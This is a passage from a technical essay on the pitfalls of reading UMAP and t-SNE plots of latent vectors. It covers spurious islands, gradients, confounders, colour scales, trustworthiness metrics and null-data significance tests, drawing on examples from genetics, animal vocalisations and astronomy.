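These results conflict with the advice of Jeon and colleagues to use UMAP and t-SNE for finding outliers. De Bodt and colleagues also write that outliers and processing errors become immediately apparent in such plots. Both the results and the advice have some support, because "outlier" covers different cases. A few odd vectors that are close to one another can form a small island, which is easy to spot. But a single remote vector has no close neighbors, and its strongest link is to a vector in some other group. A small island is therefore worth investigating, but a plot without one is no evidence that the data have no outliers.

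### Human ancestry drawn as islands

Human genetics provides a good test of whether islands can be read as categories because researchers know a great deal about the underlying variable, ancestry. It comes in proportions, so a person can have one quarter, one half or nearly all of their recent ancestors from a given region. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 3,450 people from 26 populations in the 1000 Genomes Project, using 54,000 positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter.

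UMAP produced large, tight islands for groups such as East Asians, Europeans and Africans. t-SNE produced smaller ones, some containing a single family. The islands are informative because they group people with recent shared ancestry. But de Bodt and colleagues warn that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one island instead of between two.

This follows from the way UMAP uses neighbours. Suppose a person is about equally similar to two groups, but 12 of their 15 nearest neighbours belong to the first. The 12 links outweigh the other three, and the person's dot ends up in the first island, so a small difference in similarity looks like membership of a group. A sentence half in French and half in English could end up in the French island in the same way.

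PCA showed the same people as a more continuous pattern with several arms. People from Central and South America, who tend to have Indigenous, European and African ancestry, appeared between the ends of the arms. But the PCA plot's two axes captured only 5.8% of the variance, and some groups that overlapped on the plot were separate along the third component.

A UMAP plot caused a public dispute in February 2024, when the All of Us Research Program, which collects health and genetic data from people across the United States, published it in *Nature*. The plot showed participants' genomes, coloured by self-reported race and ethnicity. *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024) quotes Ewan Birney, deputy director-general of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, who feared that many people would see such figures as evidence that race and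 ethnicity align closely with genetics.

The blog post *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity* (2024) quotes a more technical objection from Birney: "The fact that they are distinct is an artefact/feature of UMAP". A later analysis of All of Us data supports this. Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry* reports that the analysis found gradients of variation that cut across the racial and ethnic categories, and more variation within the categories than between them.

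Irizarry reproduced the problem with public data from the HapMap3 project. The sample included African Americans and Puerto Ricans, along with British, Spanish and Nigerian people to represent their European and West African ancestry. UMAP put most of the African Americans in one island and most of the Puerto Ricans in another, with some people from each population in the other's island. These people need not be mislabeled, because on the first principal component both populations spread out between the European and West African groups, with no clear gap between African Americans and Puerto Ricans. The African Americans were on average closer to the West African end.

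Irizarry also gave UMAP 100 random points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, in which every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.8. UMAP split them into separate groups, and a new sample gave a different plot. A correlation that high puts about 87% of the variance along one direction, so the points form a long, thin cloud. With only 100 points, such a cloud is bound to have some sparse stretches, and UMAP can turn these into gaps. Islands can therefore arise by chance in a small sample, but the example doesn't show how often this happens with tens of thousands of latent vectors.

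### Why the layout cuts continuous data

More data don't necessarily prevent cuts. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, studied what happens to t-SNE's loss as the number of points grows without limit. In the simplest case, where data along a line are laid out on another line, they found exactly one smooth layout that minimises the loss, and infinitely many layouts with breaks that minimise it equally well. This fits the common observation that t-SNE seems to cut data in arbitrary places.

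UMAP can break a chain of linked dots because, at long distances, the penalty for stretching a link grows only logarithmically with its length. Suppose the push between dots stretches a chain of 100 full-strength links by 50 units in total. With UMAP's default settings, stretching every link by half a unit adds about 38 to the part of the loss that pulls dots together. Breaking the chain by stretching one link 50 units and leaving the rest alone adds only about 7.5. If the penalty grew with the square of the length, as in a spectral layout, the even stretch would add 25 and the break 2,500.

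This calculation leaves out where the push would move the dots, and Calder and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover UMAP. Still, the calculation shows why white space can separate two groups of dots even when links in the neighbour graph join them.

### Clusters that merge or break up

The opposite error is to conclude from one island that the data contain only one group. Bergam and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhirong Yang and others, who found well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE failed to separate even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets didn't meet the conditions for Arora and colleagues' guarantees, so the guarantees don't justify inferring that a cluster is missing because an island is.

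Examining the neighbour graph before the layout helps to explain why an expected island is missing. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) proposes two measures for this, based on known labels. Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall measures how well the points with one label are connected, and in its most lenient form it counts same-label points as missing only if no path of same-label links reaches them. If precision is low, the groups are already mixed in the graph. If both measures are high but the plot doesn't show the group, the problem is in the layout.

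In one test on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from eight bundles in the brain, UMAP's default of 15 neighbours gave very high precision for nearly every point, but one large bundle had a recall close to 0 and appeared as many small islands. The bundles weren't mixed, but the neighbour lists were too short to keep the large one connected. Another bundle had very high recall, so its points were connected in the graph. The layout alone split it in two in one UMAP run, with a different bundle in between, while a second run with the same settings kept it whole.

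No single setting was right for all eight bundles. The t-SNE perplexity found to best balance precision and recall was 606, compared with a usual default of 30. One bundle's points became fully connected only at a perplexity of about 1,331, which brought other bundles closer together. Categories of very different sizes may therefore require several plots.

Sometimes UMAP islands don't match the labels because the labels don't match the groups in the data. Van der Hoorn and colleagues examined 735 recordings of people's movements, each with 561 measurements and one of six activity labels. In UMAP's graph, 97% of one activity's link weight went to its own points. The other five activities formed a group of two and a group of three, with heavy mixing within each group. When the researchers clustered the original data into three groups and used these as labels, precision rose considerably. By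 this distance measure the data had about three groups, so the absence of six islands would not have meant that UMAP had failed.

### Size, density, spacing and number

An island's area mostly reflects how many points it contains, so a large island for English text and a small one for Welsh may mean only that the sample contains more English. How tightly points are packed within an island depends heavily on UMAP's min_dist setting, so it doesn't measure how similar the latent vectors are.

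The spacing between islands is also an unreliable measure of difference. In the impostor datasets, groups that are barely separated in the original data can appear with a wide gap between them. De Bodt and colleagues advise authors to state that the distances between islands, and their relative positions, may not be meaningful. They also recommend removing the axis tick marks, which suggest that readers can measure these distances.

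In practice, one large cluster can produce several islands, and several small clusters can share one. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that the number of separate islands can't exceed the number of clusters in the data, but under conditions that include a strong assumption about affinity. Every pair of points in a cluster must have at least a tenth of the affinity it would have if affinity were spread evenly over the cluster. A graph with 15 neighbours per point can't satisfy this for a cluster of 5,000, because nearly all pairs have no link. The nerve-fibre bundle that broke into many pieces is an example of what can happen when the assumption fails.

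Even a perfect plot can leave the division into clusters ambiguous. Arora and colleagues give an example with nested groups, where two different divisions into three clusters fit the same plot equally well. They note that a fully separated plot determines a unique division if every cluster has fewer than twice as many points as any other.

Checking the islands with a clustering algorithm may add less evidence than one expects. Linderman and Steinerberger warn against treating t-SNE and spectral clustering as independent checks, because t-SNE's early exaggeration behaves much like spectral clustering. Yang's result suggests the same caution for UMAP.

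### When an island matches a label

If an island contains nearly all the inputs with one label and almost no other inputs, that is good evidence that the latent vectors encode the label or something correlated with it, because a large sample would rarely separate this well by chance. But it isn't evidence that the network represents the label as a discrete category.

In the genotype plots, the islands matched the population labels closely, although ancestry varies continuously and some people have ancestry from several groups. Colouring the dots by label makes this harder to notice, since someone with mixed ancestry still gets a single colour. A researcher plotting latent vectors could instead colour them by a graded measure, such as the proportion of French words in a text. If the islands contain inputs with intermediate values, the layout may have produced the gap between them. If there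 are no such inputs, the gap may come from how the researcher chose the sample.

An island may also match a label because the label is correlated with another variable. If all the toxic comments in a dataset come from one website and all the harmless ones from another, an island of toxic comments may reflect the website's formatting rather than toxicity, and the plot would look the same either way.

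Even a real gap in the latent space shows only where the vectors for the sampled inputs lie. The layers that take those vectors as input may respond gradually across the gap, so that a vector halfway between two groups produces an output halfway between theirs, or they may switch abruptly at some point. To find out which, a researcher has to move vectors into the gap and observe the model's output, as Gupta and colleagues did with the weekdays.

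## Reading smooth colour as a continuous variable

A gradual change of colour across a UMAP plot suggests that latent vectors from the same region of the latent space have similar values of the variable. Readers tend to conclude that the network represents the variable as a quantity, which is a stronger claim than the plot supports.

### What a gradient shows

UMAP doesn't use the colours when it places the dots. If the variable were unrelated to the latent vectors, neighbouring dots would differ in colour as much as two dots picked at random, and the plot would look speckled. A gradient across thousands of independent inputs is therefore good evidence that the vectors encode the variable or something correlated with it. Most of a vector's nearest neighbours in the latent space are not its nearest neighbours in the plot, so the gradient is evidence about regions of the latent space rather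 than particular pairs of vectors.

Chance correlations between position and colour tend to be larger when a plot has fewer independent values. Suppose a plot shows 500 tokens from each of 20 documents, coloured by a score for the whole document. The plot has 10,000 dots but only 20 independent scores. With 20 independent values, chance produces a correlation between −0.44 and 0.44 about 95% of the time. With 10,000, the range would be −0.02 to 0.02.

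One can check a gradient without any projection by predicting each input's value from those of its nearest neighbours in the latent space. Goffinet, Brudner and colleagues (2021) did this for mouse calls in *Low-dimensional learned feature spaces quantify individual and group differences in vocal repertoires*. They trained an autoencoder to compress a spectrogram, a 16,384-pixel picture of a sound, into 32 numbers and rebuild it from them. UMAP plots of the latent vectors for 31,440 calls showed smooth gradients in duration, maximum frequency and range of frequencies. The researchers predicted standard acoustic measurements from each call's ten nearest neighbours, and the predictions accounted for 64% to 95% of the variance, depending on the measurement.

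### Gradients without a direction or a scale

A smooth gradient doesn't imply that the variable has its own direction in the latent space. Suppose the latent vectors fill a flat disc evenly and the variable is the distance from the centre. The UMAP plot would look something like a disc, with colour changing smoothly from the middle to the rim, and nearest neighbours would predict the variable almost perfectly. A linear probe would fail completely, because in every direction the variable increases equally on both sides of the centre.

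Real latent vectors can be just as hard to read linearly. *Untangling Similarities and Differences in Star Formation Histories Across Cosmological Simulations* (2026) used latent vectors of 16 numbers, which summarise when a galaxy's stars formed, to test how well simple classifiers could identify the simulation that had produced the galaxy. A linear classifier was right 54.9% of the time, and a small neural network 94.3%.

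Equal distances in a UMAP plot also do not correspond to equal distances in the encoding. Suppose a network encodes a quantity v along a straight line, and a researcher samples 900 inputs with v between 0 and 10 and 100 inputs with v between 10 and 100. UMAP evens out the density, so about nine tenths of the plotted strip covers values below 10. With a linear colour scale, most of the strip looks uniformly dark and one end brightens quickly, which could suggest that the network has a threshold. With a logarithmic colour scale, the colour changes much more evenly, which could suggest a logarithmic encoding. The encoding is linear in both cases, and plotting v against the vectors' positions along the line would show this.

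The direction of the colour gradient on the page is also arbitrary. *FLAGS II* (2026), which maps galaxies by their light at different wavelengths, fitted each UMAP model 500 times with different random seeds. The galaxies' relative positions hardly changed, but the orientation of the whole map could change.

### Sentence length and formality

The variable behind a gradient may be one that the researcher didn't plot. Suppose a network encodes the length of a sentence along a straight line and encodes nothing else. The sentences in the sample average 20 words, with a standard deviation of 5. A researcher also has a formality score for each sentence, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the score has a correlation of 0.8 with length. The expected formality of a sentence with L words is then

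50 + 1.6 · (L − 20)

so 10-word sentences average 34 and 30-word sentences average 66. Around these averages, individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 6, because √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

UMAP places the sentences in a strip ordered by length. When the researcher colours the strip by formality, scores run from low at one end to high at the other. Individual dots vary, but the average over 15 neighbouring dots varies by only about 1.5 points, so the trend is easy to see. Predicting each sentence's formality from its ten nearest neighbours in the latent space would account for about 60% of the variance. This check confirms that the gradient exists in the latent space, but it can't show that length is responsible for it.

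The researcher can hold length fixed by running UMAP on only the sentences of exactly 20 words. These sentences have vectors that differ only by noise. Their formality scores still vary by 6 points, but this variation is unrelated to position, so the plot looks speckled.

If too few sentences have the same length, a narrow range also works. Among sentences of 19 to 21 words, length accounts for under 5% of the remaining variance in formality. A range of 15 to 25 words is too wide, because length still accounts for about 38% and a clear gradient remains.

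The reverse check is useful as well. Among sentences with a formality score of 50, length still has a standard deviation of 3 words, and a plot of these sentences coloured by length still shows a gradient. The two checks together separate the simple cases, provided the network encodes the variable strongly enough to affect which vectors are neighbours:

| What the network encodes | Formality gradient with length fixed | Length gradient with formality fixed |
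|---|---|---|
| Length only | No | Yes |
| Formality only | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

A third variable can also produce the result in the last row. If the network encodes only the number of subordinate clauses, which tends to rise with both length and formality, both gradients can remain.

Measuring the wrong version of the confounder causes a similar problem. Suppose the network encodes length in tokens and formality correlates with token count at 0.8, but the researcher holds word count fixed instead. Even if the two counts correlate at 0.95 and formality depends only on token count, formality and token count still correlate at about 0.38 among sentences with the same number of words. A faint formality gradient would remain, although the network doesn't encode formality.

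Goffinet and colleagues found that traditional acoustic measurements are often highly correlated, so three plots of the mouse calls that each show a smooth colour gradient may contain fewer than three independent findings.

### Latent spaces coloured by known physical quantities

Astronomers often train networks on simulated data, where they know the physical quantities exactly and can choose them independently. Choosing them independently removes many accidental correlations like the one between length and formality.

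*Conditional variational autoencoders for cosmological model discrimination and anomaly detection* (2025) goes further and varies one quantity at a time. Its inputs describe the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The latent vectors traced fairly distinct paths for quantities that shift the peaks in these data, but not for two others. These were A_s, the strength of the initial ripples in the universe, and τ, a measure of how much of the radiation scattered on its way to us. Both affect the overall amplitude through the combination

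A_s · e^(−2τ)

Raising τ by 0.01 lowers A_s e^(−2τ) by about 2%, and raising A_s by about 2% restores it. A network could encode only this combination, and its latent vectors would still show a gradient in τ or A_s when the other is fixed. Holding a confounder fixed therefore doesn't show whether a network encodes two variables separately when they have the same effect on the input.

For real objects, the correlations may come from how astronomers collect the data. *QUEST (Quasar Unsupervised Encoder and Synthesis Tool)* (2025) trained an autoencoder on spectra of quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies, and coloured a UMAP plot of the latent vectors by redshift, brightness and other properties. Redshift increases with distance, and surveys tend to miss faint quasars that are far away, so the distant quasars in a sample are brighter on average. A gradient in redshift therefore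 tends to produce a gradient in brightness, or vice versa.

The same study placed 13 points on the plot along the direction of increasing luminosity, converted them back into latent vectors and decoded those into spectra. The decoded spectra show what changes along the gradient, which the colours alone can't show. But they also reflect any other property that rises with luminosity along that path, so they don't isolate the effect of luminosity.

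A gradient is also weak evidence of how well the network encodes a quantity. *Deriving the star formation histories of galaxies from spectra with simulation-based inference* (2024) plotted 16-number latent vectors of synthetic galaxies and coloured them by when each galaxy had formed 10% and 90% of its stars, among other quantities. It found clear trends and took them to show that the encoding is "optimal" for recovering those histories. That conclusion is too strong. In the sentence example, the trend was clear even though the latent vectors were missing more than a third of the variance in formality.

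Measuring how well a variable can be recovered from the latent vectors avoids having to judge this from the colours in a plot. *Celia* (2026) encodes catalogues of simulated galaxies and black holes. It shows the latent vectors in a PCA plot, but uses a linear map from the full vectors to measure how much information they contain about each physical quantity.

The choice of projection can also hide a pattern. In *Autoencoder Reconstruction of Cosmological Microlensing Magnification Maps* (2025), a t-SNE plot of 12,342 latent vectors showed them separated by one property of the lensing galaxy, but the separation was not obvious with UMAP.

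### Why the age of brain organoids breaks into groups

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. De Bodt and colleagues plotted about 20,300 cells by gene activity, from organoids between 0 and 120 days old. In Laplacian eigenmaps, age ran along the first axis, and PHATE showed the same path of development. UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate groups of cells and didn't show the continuous path. A reader who saw only the UMAP plot might conclude that the cells pass through distinct stages.

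The balance between pull and push explains most of the difference. In Laplacian eigenmaps, the pull between two linked dots grows in proportion to their distance, which keeps a long strand of cells in one piece. In t-SNE, the pull at distance d is proportional to

d / (1 + d²)

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 at a distance of 1 and falls to 0.1 at a distance of 10. Once the push opens a gap in the strand, the links across the gap are too weak to close it.

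Böhm and colleagues tested this on the same kind of cells, sampled at seven ages. When they multiplied the attraction between neighbouring cells in t-SNE by 30, the path of development became clearer, and linking each cell to many more neighbours made it clearer still. They saw the same pattern in chimpanzee organoids. ForceAtlas2, a graph-drawing program that biologists often use for developing cells, gave similar pictures because its attraction also grows in proportion to distance.

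The smoother plots preserve fewer of each point's nearest neighbours. On the handwritten digits, multiplying the attraction between neighbours by 30 reduced neighbour preservation to 6%, about half of UMAP's. A smooth gradient in such a plot is good for following a long trend but poor for finding similar inputs.

Böhm and colleagues recommend UMAP, among other methods, over standard t-SNE for showing continuous paths. UMAP attracts neighbouring points more strongly than t-SNE but less strongly than ForceAtlas2, so it may keep one path intact and break another. The recommendation therefore need not conflict with the organoid plots from de Bodt and colleagues. Lowering UMAP's repulsion_strength setting makes the plot more like one from Laplacian eigenmaps.

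How the pull changes with distance matters as well as its overall strength. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* lowered the exponent b from its usual value of about 0.9 to 0.4 in either the pull or the push, but not both. When only the push changed, handwritten 3s formed a smooth continuum from right-slanted through upright to left-slanted. When only the pull changed, handwritten 1s split into branches for different writing styles, and the 3s behaved similarly. If a stays at 1.6, the new pull is about 3.6 times as strong as the default at a distance of 0.1 but less than half as strong at a distance of 10, although the study describes it as stronger. It packs close neighbours together and makes long links easier to break, which may explain the branches.

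Researchers who adjust these settings until the colour looks smooth, or until the classes separate, are building the conclusion into the plot. De Bodt and colleagues cite a user study in which novices preferred plots with gradual structure, while experts' preferences depended on the dataset.

### Rings and sheets that UMAP cuts

A periodic variable such as the time of day should form a ring in the latent space if the network encodes it as periodic. With spectral initialization, UMAP usually preserves the ring if it is evenly sampled, but uneven sampling can leave a gap in the plotted ring.

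Suppose 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over 24 hours, about 1.4 minutes apart, and their vectors lie on a ring with very little noise. At the default n_neighbors of 15, UMAP links each vector to its 14 nearest neighbours. If a stretch of the night longer than about 20 minutes has no inputs, the vectors at each edge of the gap have all 14 neighbours on their own side, and no links cross it. The graph becomes a chain, and the plot shows a line with two ends. If the gap runs from 2:45 to 3:15 in the morning, those two times are at opposite ends of the line, and a reader would conclude that they are as different as two times can be.

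An ordinary colour scale makes it harder to notice that UMAP has cut a ring open. If the scale runs from dark at 0:00 to bright at 24:00, even an intact ring changes colour abruptly at midnight. A cyclic scale, which returns to its starting colour, removes this false edge. It also gives the two ends of a cut ring nearly the same colour, which is a reason to measure how far apart they are in the latent space.

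A non-periodic variable can also be mistaken for a periodic one, because an open chain can look like most of a ring. In a spectral layout of an evenly spaced chain, the first coordinate follows cos(πx) and the second follows cos(2πx), where x is the position along the chain from 0 to 1. Since cos(2πx) = 2cos²(πx) − 1, the chain appears as a parabola. De Bodt and colleagues warn that horseshoe shapes in spectral and MDS plots may have no scientific meaning. UMAP starts from a spectral layout, so a curved strip alone doesn't show that a variable is periodic.

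The Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that any continuous map from a sphere to a page puts at least one pair of opposite points on the same spot. A projection of vectors that cover a sphere must therefore cut the surface, as world maps usually do through the Pacific, or make distant parts of it overlap. The same is true if a network encodes both the time of day and the time of year as rings, because together they form a surface like that of a doughnut.

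A sheet with edges, such as one formed by the latitude and longitude of towns in one country, can lie flat, but UMAP may still tear it where points are sparse. If the colours match across a gap, the gap may be a tear in one continuous sheet rather than a boundary between two groups.

UMAP can easily break a continuous path into pieces, as it did with birdsong. Goffinet and colleagues took 60-millisecond windows from the songs of 20 zebra finches, starting a new window every 8 milliseconds. Successive windows share 87% of their sound, so a song should form an unbroken strand, but UMAP typically split the songs into several pieces. The researchers kept the strands whole by multiplying the distances between successive windows by 0.001 before running UMAP. The resulting plot is good for comparing a young bird's song with its tutor's, but it is not evidence that the songs are continuous, because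 the researchers imposed that continuity.

### Whether animal calls form types or a continuum

Biologists commonly sort the ultrasonic calls of mice into types and study how often each type occurs. Goffinet and colleagues asked whether the types exist. Their UMAP plot of 14,270 syllables from one zebra finch showed clear clusters, while 17,400 calls from one mouse formed a single mass. When they coloured the mouse plot with labels from existing software, the types overlapped.

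Since UMAP might have distorted the data, they examined the question using the latent vectors themselves. They compared silhouette scores with those of Gaussian noise that had the same covariance. Both species scored above the noise, but the mouse calls were closer to it than to birdsong. They also fitted clusters to separate parts of the data. Six finch clusters came out almost identical each time, whereas the mouse results were much less consistent beyond two clusters. Even very different mouse calls could be connected by a series of recorded calls with small steps between them, which was not true of the finch syllables.

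These tests are good evidence for a continuum in the mice studied. The finch data did have one advantage, because the researchers had used a UMAP plot to remove eight clusters of wrongly divided syllables before the analysis. They cleaned the mouse data in a similar way, but less extensively.

Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner (2020) compared the vocalizations of many species in *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires*. They ran UMAP directly on spectrograms and called the resulting plane a latent space, so their plots don't show the inside of a neural network. Mouse calls again formed one mass, zebra finch syllables formed separate clusters, and gibbon calls fell in between. Across 289 individual animals, songbirds had significantly more clustered calls than mammals.

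However, they measured clustering on the UMAP plots. In their own data on Cassin's vireo, a North American songbird, syllable types had a silhouette score of 0.252 in the spectrograms and 0.772 after UMAP. Some of the clustering they measured must therefore come from UMAP. The difference between birds and mammals could still be real, but it would be more convincing if they had measured it before applying UMAP.

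A repertoire can also contain both distinct types and gradations. *Graded calls of the smallest terrestrial mammal, the Etruscan shrew* used UMAP on 22 acoustic measurements of 1,131 calls and found one compact cloud and one large cloud with gradual variation. It then used soft clustering, which gives each call a degree of membership in every cluster. *Unsupervised discovery of family specific vocal usage in the Mongolian gerbil* fitted 70 clusters to an autoencoder's latent vectors and used UMAP only for display. It is better to cluster the latent vectors first and plot them afterwards, though such a clustering model would also split a continuum into clusters.

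Whether data look continuous can depend on the sample size. Goffinet and colleagues note that a large enough sample may fill real gaps with a few intermediate calls. Böhm and colleagues plotted a line of 20 clouds whose neighbouring centres were six standard deviations apart, so about one point in 740 lies beyond the midpoint towards a given neighbour. That is one or two points with 1,000 per cloud, but it would be about 1,350 if a million were drawn from each. Even with 1,000 points per cloud, the layout with the strongest pull would have shown a smooth gradient if coloured by position along the line, although the original data had hardly any points between the clouds.

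Even if the latent vectors vary continuously, whatever uses them may respond in steps. Goffinet and colleagues point out that swamp sparrows' behaviour and neurons both respond categorically to gradual changes in the duration of a syllable. Human listeners likewise perceive consonants as separate sounds, even though the consonants shade smoothly into one another in the plots by Sainburg and colleagues. For a neural network, moving the latent vectors can show whether the response comes in steps, as it did for the weekday ring.

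### Colour scales and drawing order

The way a researcher colours and draws the dots can create or hide a gradient. De Bodt and colleagues recommend perceptually uniform colour scales, in which equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour. Rainbow scales instead change quickly around yellow and cyan, which can make a smooth quantity look banded. If the values have a meaningful midpoint, such as zero on a scale from negative to positive sentiment, a diverging scale with a neutral colour at that point is better.

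The limits of the colour scale also affect which differences are visible. If one input has a value of 1,000 and the rest lie between 0 and 50, they share the lowest 5% of the scale and look almost identical. Ending the scale at the 99th percentile would make their differences visible, but the caption should report the cutoff. A logarithmic scale suits quantities that vary multiplicatively, and *Celia* uses one for some of its physical quantities.

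In a plot with many thousands of dots, most of them may lie underneath others, and the order of drawing determines which colours are visible. Some software draws the highest values last. Suppose a variable is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and has no connection with position. Where m dots overlap, the visible one then has an average value of

100 · m / (m + 1)

which is 67 for two dots and 95 for 20. Dense regions look high and sparse regions look low, so the plot shows a gradient from the middle of each island to its edge when there is none in the data. Drawing the dots in random order prevents this.

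De Bodt and colleagues also suggest smaller and more transparent dots. Transparency shows density well, but it blends colours, so a region where half the inputs have a value of 0 and half have a value of 100 can look much like a region where all of them are near 50. Maps that show the average value in each small cell have the same problem, but a second map of the spread within each cell would distinguish the two cases.

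For categories, the main difficulty is the number of colours. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) plots images of astronomical objects and colours only five classes, leaving the rest grey, because readers can't tell 50 colours apart. In a second plot, it goes through the images in random order and overlays thumbnails of some of them to show what kinds of objects occupy each region. A plot of a language model's latent vectors can use short pieces of text in the same way. If sentences get visibly longer along a supposed formality gradient, the reader has reason to suspect that the gradient reflects length.

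## Testing a pattern in the original latent space

A pattern in a UMAP plot may come from the latent vectors, from chance in the sample or from the layout. To tell these apart, it makes sense to start with checks that apply to any plot, then use tests specific to islands, gradients and single dots.

### Are neighbours in the picture neighbours in the data?

If N(i) contains the k nearest neighbours of point i in the latent space and M(i) its k nearest in the picture, neighbour preservation is the average over all points of

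|N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

If the dots were arranged at random, the average would be k/(n − 1), because each of the other n − 1 points would be equally likely to appear in M(i). With 10,000 vectors and k = 15, that is 0.15%.

Trustworthiness also takes into account how wrong the false neighbours are. Let r(i, j) be the rank of point j among i's neighbours in the latent space, where the nearest has rank 1, and let F(i) contain the points that are in M(i) but not in N(i). Then

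T = 1 − 2 / (n·k·(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

where j runs over F(i) and k is less than half of n. With 100 points and k = 10, the fraction in front of the sums is 2/169,000. If each point has four false neighbours with true ranks around 20, the penalties add up to 4,000 and T is 0.95. If the true ranks are around 50, T is 0.81.

A random arrangement has a trustworthiness of about 0.5, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Large samples also make high scores easy to reach. With 10,000 vectors and k = 15, a plot can score 0.95 even if every neighbour it shows is false and those neighbours rank 500th on average in the original latent space. Its neighbour preservation would be zero, so it is worth reporting both measures.

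Continuity uses the same formula as trustworthiness with the two spaces exchanged, so it penalises a plot for separating points that are neighbours in the original space. *Efficient visualization of chemical space* uses both measures to detect these separations as well as false neighbours, which are close only in the plot.

Dobesova, Dinh and Novak (2026), in *Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning*, give a good example of how to report such scores. They described each of 100 European cities by 1,543 numbers, which record how often combinations of land uses occur close together. They made 54 UMAP plots, using three values of n_neighbors, three of min_dist, two distance measures and three random seeds, and reported the range of each score.

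| Measure | Range over 54 plots | Random arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 nearest neighbours kept | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.85 to 0.91 | about 0.5 |
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.52 to 0.73 | 0 |
| Agreement of clusters found in the plot with clusters found in the data | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0 |

The last row uses the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The ranges show that the plot was of some use at every setting but never accurate enough to replace the data.

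An average score for how well a plot keeps neighbours together can hide a region where it does so badly. If the plot keeps almost no neighbours in an island with 5% of the dots, but 30% everywhere else, the average is still about 28.5%. The score should therefore also be calculated for only the dots in the pattern.

### Rerunning with different data as well as different seeds

UMAP involves randomness, so researchers often rerun it with several seeds. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) did this for 31 datasets at the default settings, with up to 1,000 runs for each. It compared the plots by Procrustes distance, which is what remains after shifting, rotating and rescaling one plot to fit another as closely as possible. With both plots centred and scaled to a standard size, this is the smallest value of

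Σ ‖aᵢ − s·R·bᵢ‖²

over all rotations or reflections R and scale factors s, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the positions of the same point in the two plots. A plot that merely comes out upside down has a distance of zero.

The results differed greatly between datasets. For 200 points on circles in three dimensions, the number of visible groups and outliers changed from run to run, so a cluster count from a single plot would have depended on the random seed.

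The opposite happened with 3,000 points from a single Gaussian distribution (three-dimensional according to the text, but two-dimensional according to the list of datasets). The median of 1,000 aligned plots was almost identical to any one of them, but every plot showed patches of higher and lower density that the Gaussian distribution doesn't have.

A new seed changes the random pushes between dots but leaves the neighbour graph and the spectral starting layout nearly the same. If the sample happens to be thin somewhere, every run starts from a graph with that thin patch in it. So there is reason to doubt a pattern that changes between seeds, but staying the same is only weak evidence that a pattern is real. McInnes and colleagues presented stability as an advantage of UMAP over t-SNE, having found that UMAP plots of subsamples matched the plot of the full data more closely. That stability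 is useful when comparing plots, but it doesn't rule out artefacts.

Adding noise to the vectors is a stricter test because it changes the graph. Suppose 1,000 values lie at random between 0 and 100. Their average spacing is 0.1, but the widest gap will typically be about 0.75 by chance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would scatter points into that gap but would not fill a gap of 10 units. In the ensemble study, adding 1% or 5% noise before combining the plots reduced the spurious patches without much loss of quality on average. Larger amounts made the plots worse locally but improved some large-scale measures.

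Subsampling shows whether a pattern depends on a few points, but it is less effective at detecting gaps that arose by chance. If a region should contain 20 points but contains 10, a random half of the data will have about five points there when it should have 10, so the region will still look half empty. New inputs avoid this problem, and it is usually easy to run more text or images through a neural network. If no more inputs exist, researchers can set aside half of the existing ones before making the first plot.

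### Putting structureless data through the same pipeline

Null data show what the pipeline draws when there is nothing to find. The usual choice is Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the latent vectors, which Goffinet and colleagues used for the mouse calls. The procedure is:

1. Calculate the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the latent vectors.
2. Generate the same number of vectors as x = m + Lz, where LLᵀ = C and z contains independent standard normal numbers.
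3. Apply the same normalisation, PCA, distance measure and UMAP settings.
4. Calculate the same score for the real data and for each of B null datasets.

If b of the B null datasets score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). For example, if there are 99 null datasets and none scores as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

SigClust, a test explained in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014), follows this plan with a score called the cluster index. It splits the data in two with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and divides the sum of squared distances to the two centres by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean. A low index looks like strong clustering. But splitting a single one-dimensional Gaussian at its middle already gives an index of

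1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36

so two "clusters" can account for 64% of the variance in data that have none. Comparing the index with null data prevents this mistake.

The covariance is hard to estimate when the latent vectors are long. A matrix estimated from 1,000 vectors in 2,304 dimensions has at most 999 nonzero eigenvalues, so null data generated from it would not vary in at least 1,305 directions. SigClust rotates the data so that only the eigenvalues need estimating, then adjusts them. Another option is to reduce the real data with PCA first and build the null data in the smaller space.

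Rejecting a Gaussian null hypothesis shows only that the data don't come from a single Gaussian distribution, which is how *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) states its alternative hypothesis. Vectors that lie along a curve or around a ring, or that include a few huge values, would also make the test reject the null, even without separate groups. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) compares the data with a distribution that has a single peak but need not be Gaussian. This is a fairer comparison for latent vectors with heavy tails, but neither test replaces a direct search for a gap between groups.

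### Looking for the gap between two islands

The silhouette score of the islands, calculated from latent-space distances, is the most common test. It needs a null comparison too, because no fixed threshold works. Two examples show how misleading the raw number can be:

- Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and cut at 0.5 have an average silhouette score of about 0.63, although there is no gap.
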